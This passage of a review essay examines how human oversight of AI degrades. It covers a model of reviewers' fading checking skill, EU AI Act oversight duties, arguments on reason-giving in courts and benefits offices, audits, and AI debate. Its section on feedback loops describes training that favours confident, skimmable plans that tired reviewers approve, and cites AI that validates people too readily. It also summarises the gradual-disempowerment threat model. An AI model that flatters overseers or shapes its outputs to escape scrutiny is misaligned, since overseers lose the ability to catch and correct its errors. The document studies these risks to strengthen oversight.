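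They claim that oversight collapses abruptly once understanding falls below this minimum. They base this on other people's research and do not locate such a threshold in any profession. A gradual loss could look much the same from outside. In the invented example, the hospital would fail suddenly when the error rate rose to 10%, even if its reviewers had been getting slightly worse every year. A hospital facing a true threshold would need to find out where it was, while in a gradual decline any extra practice would help.

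### A model of how checking ability runs down

The hospital in the example never decided to let its reviewers' skills weaken. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows that an organisation might choose to let this happen, even if it foresaw the loss of skill and bore the full cost of every missed error.

In their model, staff look for a particular kind of error with the help of an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. For example, a hospital might have software that checks X-ray reports for missed fractures. Verification capacity is the staff's trained ability to detect these errors without the checker.

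The model uses d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone can tell errors from correct work. Its square adds up across independent sources of evidence. In simplified notation:

d′² = B + K + G

B is the evidence available to people without special training, K is verification capacity, and G is what the checker contributes. When the checker is unavailable, G is zero in Gan and Gan's numerical illustration. If staff wrongly flag 5% of correct work, the share of errors they detect is:

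Detection = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the score into a probability, and 1.645 is the value that keeps false alarms at 5%. In one case, B is 0.25, K is 2.46 and G is 6.25. Staff then detect 91% of errors with the checker (d′² = 8.96, d′ ≈ 2.99) and 50% without it (d′² = 2.71, d′ ≈ 1.65).

Capacity changes from one period to the next:

Next period's K = qK + u

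Here q is the share of capacity that survives each period, and u is the amount that practice and training add. In the illustration, q is 0.85, so an organisation with a capacity of 2.46 loses about 0.37 each period and must add the same amount to maintain its capacity. It can do this by having staff do some routine work by hand, which is slower than using the AI, or by paying for separate training.

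The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises their cost plus the expected harm from missed errors. If it gets a better checker, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation provides less practice and training. The table shows the results after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with the checker | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
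|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker is the least prepared to lose it, as Bainbridge would have predicted, even though its managers have not been careless. Over a long period that includes interruptions, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the least informative checker. During interruptions, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Whether the best checker is better overall depends on how much harm errors do during an interruption. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has less reason to keep staff in practice. If an organisation with the intermediate checker bears 30% of the harm, it detects only 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% if it bears all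 of the harm.

Retraining after a failure may come too late. Suppose an organisation needs a capacity of at least 1, keeps 90% of its capacity each period, and has to wait four periods before new training helps. It must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, because its capacity will shrink three times before the training takes effect. The general rule is:

Starting K ≥ K* ÷ q^(L − 1)

K* is the capacity the organisation needs and L is the number of periods before new training helps. The rule assumes that no earlier training is due to take effect in the meantime and that checking by hand during the interruption does not restore any skill.

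Gan and Gan recommend deciding what share of errors staff should detect without the checker, calculating the capacity this requires, and testing whether staff have it. The tests should use new cases with known answers, including planted errors. They should also count false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. Organisations would repeat the tests to learn how quickly the skill fades.

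They also suggest borrowing from US rules for nuclear reactor operators. An operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active, and must pass an annual operating test. An operator who works too few shifts must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Aviation regulators have been less thorough. They had encouraged pilots to fly by hand, but a 2016 audit found that they could not easily determine how often pilots did so.

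A minimum standard need not be expensive. In the illustration, guaranteeing 50% detection without the checker adds nothing to total costs with the two less informative checkers and about 15% with the best one. Staff can also catch more errors during an interruption by flagging more work. If they accept false alarms on 20% of correct work instead of 5%, the organisation with the best checker initially detects 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%.

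All of these figures come from parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, not from a real organisation. The main result also requires that a better checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker is working, but some tools make expert interpretation more valuable. As evidence that skills fade, they cite the colonoscopy study and research on pilots, though they acknowledge that neither isolates the cause. They propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order, then repeatedly testing the teams without it.

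The model covers only the detection of errors, so to include reason-giving, an organisation would also have to measure the share of detected errors that staff can explain. If staff who detect 50% of errors without the checker could explain 80% of those, they could make a case for correcting 40% of all errors. The model does not estimate how fast the ability to explain errors would fade. The evidence that pilots lost more of their thinking skills than of their manual control only weakly suggests that it might fade faster than the ability to detect them.

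### When people's judgments feed back into the AI

Developers commonly use human feedback to train language models and people's approval to help evaluate deployed systems, so an AI's quality can depend on its reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could create a feedback loop. In this loop, a tired reviewer approves an AI's plan because it reads well. Developers count the approval as a success, so training favours confident plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer less likely to look closely. The argument mainly concerns AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and may repeatedly ask their users for permission.

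Reviewers who copy the AI can also deprive developers of the information they need to improve it. Suppose the 10,000 recommendations are yes-or-no decisions, the AI gets 400 of them wrong, and reviewers working alone judge 80% of cases correctly. The reviewers disagree with the AI in 2,240 cases and are right in 320 of those. If they instead copy the AI in three-quarters of cases, chosen at random, and judge the rest themselves, their overall accuracy rises from 80% to 92%, because the AI is more accurate than they are. But they now correct only 80 of its errors, down from 320, and endorse the rest.

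If independent reviewers' mistakes are scattered, most of their answers are right even on the kinds of cases the AI gets wrong, so developers could use those answers to correct the AI. Once reviewers copy the AI, most of their answers on those cases are wrong. Retraining the AI on the copied answers would tend to reinforce its mistakes, even though those answers are more accurate overall than the independent ones.

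Stated reasons could help developers find which 320 of the 2,240 objections were right. For example, if a reviewer cites a recent operation, developers can check the patient's record for it. But if she took her reason from the AI's explanation, it gives them no new information. Asking more reviewers wouldn't help either, because ten doctors who repeat the same explanation provide no more evidence than one.

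Gan and Gan's model can be used to detect this overlap. If staff score a d′² of 2.71 alone and the checker scores 6.25 alone, they should reach 8.96 together, provided that their evidence is independent and staff make full use of the checker. If they reach only 7, they may be relying on the same information, or staff may be deferring to the checker and neglecting their own knowledge. The test measures overlap in judgments, so researchers would need to compare reasons separately.

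Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility. They do not follow a real system through repeated rounds of training on careless approvals. Some parts of the loop are supported by research they cite, in which people preferred and trusted AI models that validated them too readily. They also cite a study in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The brain recordings from the essay-writing study, which they include as evidence that AI use weakens thinking, are much less convincing.

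They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The distinction is fair, but developers may be able to weaken the loop without waiting for people to adapt. For example, they could train a diagnostic system on whether a later scan found a clot instead of whether a doctor approved the diagnosis. Outcomes are less useful for bail decisions because they are missing for detained defendants.

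### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending and the courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect faults, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

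Article 14 mostly concerns what the system makes possible, and doesn't require overseers to state why they accepted or rejected an output. But a stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. The European Commission's *Article 26* addresses part of this problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how these people should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work.

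For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt uses such as policing and border control. The second person adds a check only if she examines the match herself rather than just trusting the AI or her colleague.

These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers delayed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The amendment also softened organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understand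 AI sufficiently, and now requires only that they take measures to support that understanding.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes that oversight rules should require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system. Its claim that people lose this ability relies on earlier research, including flight-simulator studies. Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains no requirement this strong. To protect reason-giving too, overseers would have to explain the override to someone who could question them.

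### From individual reviewers to whole institutions

Institutions usually have several layers of review, so one layer can catch errors that another misses. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 errors, and each of three layers catches 40% of the errors that reach it. The first leaves 600, the second 360 and the third 216. But if all three rely on the same AI and miss the same errors, 600 get through. An appeal court could face this problem if it used an AI to review rulings that the same AI had helped to draft.

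The people who weigh reasons can also become overloaded. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled after the conference began requiring authors to review. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 32%. A hospital or court could similarly collect more written reasons than its senior staff have time to judge.

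*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry to society as a whole. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and thinking. As AI replaces that work and thinking, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Even without an AI seizing power, people could lose influence through many separate decisions that each seemed sensible, such as using AI to clear a court's backlog. Losses in one area could also lead to losses in another. For example, companies that no longer needed workers might use their wealth to influence the law.

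Weaker reason-giving could make it harder to take decisions back from AI. People who want to do so have to say what the AI is getting wrong, and officials have to understand the complaint well enough to act on it. If both groups get their reasons from AI, they may keep the legal power to overrule it but rarely see grounds for doing so.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure such a decline, and it is a further inference that weaker reason-giving would play a role in it. Institutions also functioned with poor reasons before AI. In the 1970s, for example, judges relied on prosecutors' bail recommendations, although a defence lawyer could argue with the prosecutor and propose a reason of her own. To look for an early sign that people are losing this ability, researchers could count how many successful appeals against AI-assisted decisions over several years rested on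 a ground that the lawyers' and judges' AI systems had not suggested.

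## Whether oversight needs people who can state reasons

Counting such appeals makes sense only if overseeing AI requires people who can say what is wrong with a decision. Some philosophers and lawyers think it does, while others think nobody needs to explain a system's individual outputs if its record is good enough. A compromise is to let AI help people with their reasons. Much of the dispute concerns what officials owe the people they make decisions about, which no experiment can settle. But several of the arguments also depend on how people and organisations behave.

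### What an office owes a claimant

Suppose a woman claims unemployment benefit after leaving a warehouse job. She says she had good cause to leave, because her employer moved her to night shifts and she had nobody to look after her son. The benefits office refuses her claim because a model predicts that it is invalid.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that adequate reasons are part of respecting a person's agency. Applied to this claimant, their argument runs as follows:

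1. The state should treat the people it has power over as rational agents.
2. To treat the claimant as one, the office must tell her why it refused her in particular.
3. If nobody can check or explain the model's prediction, the office cannot tell her.
4. So the office fails to respect her agency, even if the prediction is correct.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi consider this a drawback, but think accuracy and speed will often outweigh it. They also exempt systems whose outputs a person can verify, such as face recognition, where an official can compare the two photographs herself.

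Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that explaining a model's design, including the data it learned from and the tests for bias, does not explain its decision in a particular case. They compare the office to a human official who refuses a benefit and, when asked why, explains only who appointed her, under which laws, and how she guards against bias. The claimant still would not know why the claim failed. Their argument seems right, and it means the office needs someone who can work out from the file whether the claimant had good cause to leave.

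The political version of the argument is about legitimacy. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues that coercive public decisions must be legitimate. He thinks relying on algorithms threatens that legitimacy because they increasingly limit people's opportunities to take part in the decisions and to understand them. He models this on David Estlund's argument that expertise does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. Danaher doubts that either resisting these systems or accommodating them would succeed without risking other things people value.

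Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. He also doubts that standards developed for human rulers apply to algorithms. On the first point, the claimant's case depends on how the opacity affects her. If she can't appeal because she can't find out what to dispute, Volkov and Danaher could both object to the refusal. But if she can get a full new hearing from a person, Volkov could more easily accept the use of the model.

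### Decision-makers who can answer for a ruling

In court, who makes a decision may matter as well as how it is explained. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas considers replacing judges with AI. He argues that the rule of law respects people's ability to guide their own conduct by reasons, and that this requires a judge who reaches a result because the law supports it, takes responsibility for it, and treats the parties as people who can reason about the same law. Current AI cannot commit itself to the law in this way, so he thinks even its legally correct rulings would lack something valuable.

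His example of a correct result reached on the wrong basis is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. An AI judge might similarly base the right verdict on the names of the law firms and then produce a sound legal justification for it.

The best reply comes from legal scholars Tasioulas discusses. Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions did. Cass Sunstein points out that human judges are inconsistent. In one US study of asylum cases assigned at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An applicant facing the stricter judge might prefer a more consistent judge, even one that can't answer for its rulings. Tasioulas accepts that such gains could sometimes outweigh the values he defends.

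Tasioulas also argues that deciding real cases exercises people's judgment in a way that discussing hypothetical ones does not. If AI decided the cases, people might lose the ability to scrutinise its rulings and to tell whether those rulings were still good. That should worry even someone who cares only about results. Tasioulas offers no data on this, and the evidence of deskilling in other professions makes his argument plausible but does not establish it.

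In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) argues that keeping a human signature on a ruling is not enough. He discusses a plan in Nevada to have a Google AI service draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs the draft if they agree with it. If they disagree, they have to revise it, and the department investigates the discrepancy, so agreeing is less work, as it is under New Jersey's rule for judges. A carelessly signed ruling could also be hard to overturn, because a court reviewing the case cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

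Pasquale argues that some decisions require the responsible person to think about the case herself. He cites Tickner v Chapman, an Australian case in which a minister had relied on a summary of people's representations about a sacred site. The judges held that the minister could have help finding out what the representations contained, but had to form his own view of them.

Defenders of the Nevada plan could reply that clerks have long drafted rulings for judges. Pasquale answers that a clerk applies legal reasoning to facts, while a language model predicts words, but a model's draft may still be better reasoned than a clerk's. His stronger answer is that the decision-maker has a duty to consider the case, whoever wrote the draft. This applies equally to a judge who signs her clerk's draft without reading the file.

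Such a duty is harder to enforce. Pasquale describes the legal scholar Adam Samaha's doubts about "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials had really considered their cases. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, and audits cost money. Samaha also thinks rubber-stamping is sometimes a reasonable way to get decent decisions at a tolerable cost. Pasquale himself would not demand a full explanation when a camera has filmed a driver running a red light.

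### Trusting a system that nobody can explain

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, deny that people need to know how a system reached its decision. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. People can reasonably trust something they don't understand if it works and credible institutions have tested it. Paracetamol is an example, since scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain.
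2. Understanding a system does not make it trustworthy. A fully transparent formula for allocating organs would be unacceptable if it penalised patients who drove red sports cars.
3. A person affected by a decision needs good ethical grounds for it, and those grounds need not describe what happened inside the model.
4. So people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if they cannot readily understand it.

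Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. Faithful reasons have to be motivating ones. Babic and colleagues think software built to explain a complex model can't give motivating reasons, though it is supposed to. Such software often fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, so a formula that accounts for one applicant's refusal may be wrong about the next applicant.

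In their main example, a model ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the rest to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is ranked 57th, would gain little from hearing how the model weighted its variables. He needs to know whether anyone can defend the ranking on the basis of how much each patient needs a kidney and is likely to benefit from one.

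This position still requires people who can state reasons. Babic and colleagues want people rather than software to justify decisions, because data about what most people believe cannot determine what is right. Someone at the hospital has to be able to defend Tom's place or admit that it is indefensible, but doesn't have to know how the model arrived at it.

The best reply is that a justified policy can still go wrong in a particular case. Babic and colleagues themselves give the example of a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and turns away far more Black patients than white ones. White patients may be sicker, or the hospital's measure of sickness may be missing illness in Black patients. The policy sounds equally good either way, so somebody has to examine individual refusals and say what the measure missed.

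### Audits, outcomes and appeals

A more radical view is that organisations should oversee AI by its results, without requiring anyone to explain each decision. Oversight exists to keep errors and harm low, and an organisation can measure both with audits, outcome statistics and appeal rates.

Suppose the benefits office refuses 10,000 claims a year, 400 of them wrongly. Auditors who re-examine a random 500 refusals would find about 20 errors, which would put the error rate at roughly 2% to 6%. An annual audit of this size would be enough to detect a large increase, and the office would need people to reason carefully through 500 cases instead of 10,000. The audit would also catch errors that any single reviewer might attribute to bad luck.

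But the auditors have to know that a refusal was wrong, and nothing that happens later will show whether the warehouse worker had good cause to leave her job. An auditor has to decide that from the evidence and the law, and be able to defend her answer to the office. If the auditor asks the same model, she will probably confirm its mistakes.

Appeal rates depend even more on stated reasons. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 400 people, and 80 of them appeal, 60 successfully. The office then replaces its specific refusal letters with vague ones, and only 20 of the 400 appeal, 15 successfully. Successful appeals have fallen by three-quarters, while the number of wrong refusals has stayed the same. This is partly why the slight fall in appeals in Pakistani districts with more JudgeGPT-trained judges is hard to interpret.

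An audit is probably the best way to find out how often a system is wrong. To correct the system, the office also needs people who can say what the 20 wrong refusals have in common. This group is much smaller than the system's users, but its members still need a way to practice that skill.

Some good overseers may be unable to give much of a reason for their decisions. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that trained judgment can guide the use of systems nobody fully understands, even when that judgment is hard to put into words. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler who can tell from subtle cues what the animal is about to do. Their examples are mostly military, and they don't measure how well such judgment works.

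An official with this kind of skill could reasonably decline to act on a recommendation that felt wrong. Her colleagues would have less information than if she gave reasons, but they could record how often her objections were right. If 60 of her 100 unexplained objections turned out to be right, in an office where only 4% of refusals were wrong, they should review the case whenever she objected. They would still need someone else to find out what she had noticed.

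### AI that drafts, criticises or argues both sides

Colleagues, clerks and opposing lawyers have always helped people work out their reasons. AI can provide similar help at any hour for little money, so it might make people better at overseeing AI. But an overseer might then depend on the system she oversees, and a fault in it could affect both the decision and her reasons for approving it.

Suppose the transcription software left out what the warehouse worker said about the night shifts at her hearing. The AI recommends refusing her claim and drafts a ruling that she gave no good cause for leaving. The referee checks the draft against the transcript and finds that they match. If the referee asks the AI to criticise the draft, it uses the same incomplete transcript, as would two AI systems arguing for and against the claim. The referee could find what was left out by listening to the recording.

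The kind of help matters more when the evidence is complete. A draft gives the referee reasons before she has any of her own, whereas criticism can start from reasons she has already written. Hendrickx suggests using a chatbot as a critic, although judges with JudgeGPT seldom asked it for criticism. If the AI argues both sides, the referee can at least see that there is something to decide.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. They hoped people would find it easier to recognise a flaw someone points out than to find it themselves. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024, asking judges questions about stories they could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate between AI systems, compared with 60% without one. This result is encouraging for decisions made with AI help,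 but it doesn't show whether the judges could have defended their answers afterwards.

A critic from a different developer would reduce the risk of shared faults, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. An office could measure how much the human adds by planting 40 errors in the recommendations and giving the referee an AI critic. If she rejected 30 of the errors, and the critic had already flagged 29 of those, her own reasoning would have contributed one correction. The office would then be relying on the critic and would need another way to check it.

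### Reasons that were never the real ones

One objection to all of these arguments is that the reasons people give for their decisions are often not the real ones. In the choice blindness experiments, people readily explained choices they had not made. If a judge's stated reasons may not be why she decided as she did, it seems unfair to reject an AI for the same defect.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that a person who sometimes misreports her reasons is still not inscrutable, because others can question her and think enough like her to criticise her answers. Tasioulas adds that a human judge can at least aim to decide for the reasons she gives. Both replies have some force, but Sarid and Ben-Zvi also assume that people generally know what motivates them. The experiments on advice and choice make that assumption doubtful when a recommendation has influenced someone without her noticing.

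A stated reason can be useful once it is public, even if it isn't the real one. Suppose a judge detains a man because the charge involves a gun, but writes that the reason is a hearing he missed last year. His lawyer can check that against the court record, or argue on appeal that he was in hospital that day. Babic and colleagues point out that US appeal courts usually assess the reasons a trial judge gave without asking whether those were her real reasons.

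Because the judge wrote down her reason, others can also test it against her decisions in later cases. If she releases another defendant who missed a hearing, a lawyer can ask what the difference was. Suppose 40% of the people she detained had missed a hearing, and so had 40% of those she released in otherwise similar cases. Missed hearings would then seem to make little difference to her decisions, however often she cites them.

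Courts occasionally reject a publicly stated reason because it was not the real one. Sarid and Ben-Zvi discuss Department of Commerce v New York, a 2019 case about adding a citizenship question to the US census. The government said it needed the data to enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court found that the evidence did not fit this explanation and insisted on a genuine one. The judges could compare the stated reason with the evidence only because the government had been required to give a reason.

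Public reasons do much less to correct the real cause of a decision, in this case the judge's view of gun cases. Holding her to her stated reasons also requires that they be specific, that the records be searchable and that a lawyer have time to search them.

AI drafting could weaken this check. A judge who writes her own reasons tends to remember some of them and may feel bound by them. A model can produce a suitable justification for each case even if it conflicts with one she signed last month. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that switches from treating the sickest patients to treating the poorest, and think it would owe people an explanation. If AI writes the reasons, they could change from case to case without anyone deciding to change them. But AI could also search a judge's past rulings for inconsistencies, if courts let lawyers use it that way.

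### Who has to write the reasons

People affected by a decision seem to care a good deal about what the reasons for it contain. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) surveyed 4,250 people chosen to resemble the German population in age, gender and education. Each read about three official decisions, on an asylum seeker's request to move nearer his sister, a mother's application for a daycare place, and a student's application for a master's degree.

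The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either decisions signed by a human official or notices stating that the process was fully automated. They also varied the reasons. They asked participants to rate the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and averaged the two ratings. The table shows the results for the daycare decision.

| What the refusal letter contained | How much fairer people rated the human decision |
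|---|---|
| No reason | 0.63 points |
| A statement that the office follows the applicable regulations | 0.81 points |
| The general criteria for allocating places | 0.51 points |
| The criteria, and that she might have got a place by considering centres further away | 0.36 points |
| The criteria, and that the centres she chose had no places | 0.26 points |

Across the three decisions, the gap in fairness ratings between human and automated decisions was 0.17 or 0.21 points with individual reasons and more than 0.47 points otherwise. In the asylum and university cases, the gap was no longer statistically significant when the letter gave individual reasons. Individual reasons raised the ratings of both human and automated decisions, but they raised the ratings of automated decisions more. The estimates imply that people rated an automated decision with an individual reason about 0.6 points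 fairer than a human decision with no reason.

So people may not insist on a human author if the letter deals with the applicant's own case. This counts against requiring an official to write every letter just to make the process seem fair. Individual reasons helped most when the decision was automated, so it seems slightly odd that German law allows exceptions to the duty to give reasons in such cases, as Henning and Langenbach note.

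The researchers wrote all the reasons in the experiment and made them simple and apparently accurate, so it does not show that software can write reasons unchecked. Even the statement about applicable regulations, which explained nothing, made decisions seem fairer than giving no reason did. In the university case, it did about as well as individual reasons when a human had signed the letter. An office could therefore raise its fairness ratings with letters that would be useless for an appeal.

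Henning and Langenbach also varied only who made the decision, so they did not test a letter in which a human decided and an AI wrote the reasons, or one in which an official explained an automated decision. They measured how fair the decisions seemed to readers, not how well anyone could give reasons. If the mother wrote back that one of her chosen centres had just advertised a free place, someone at the office would need to be able to check this and tell her whether the refusal still stood.
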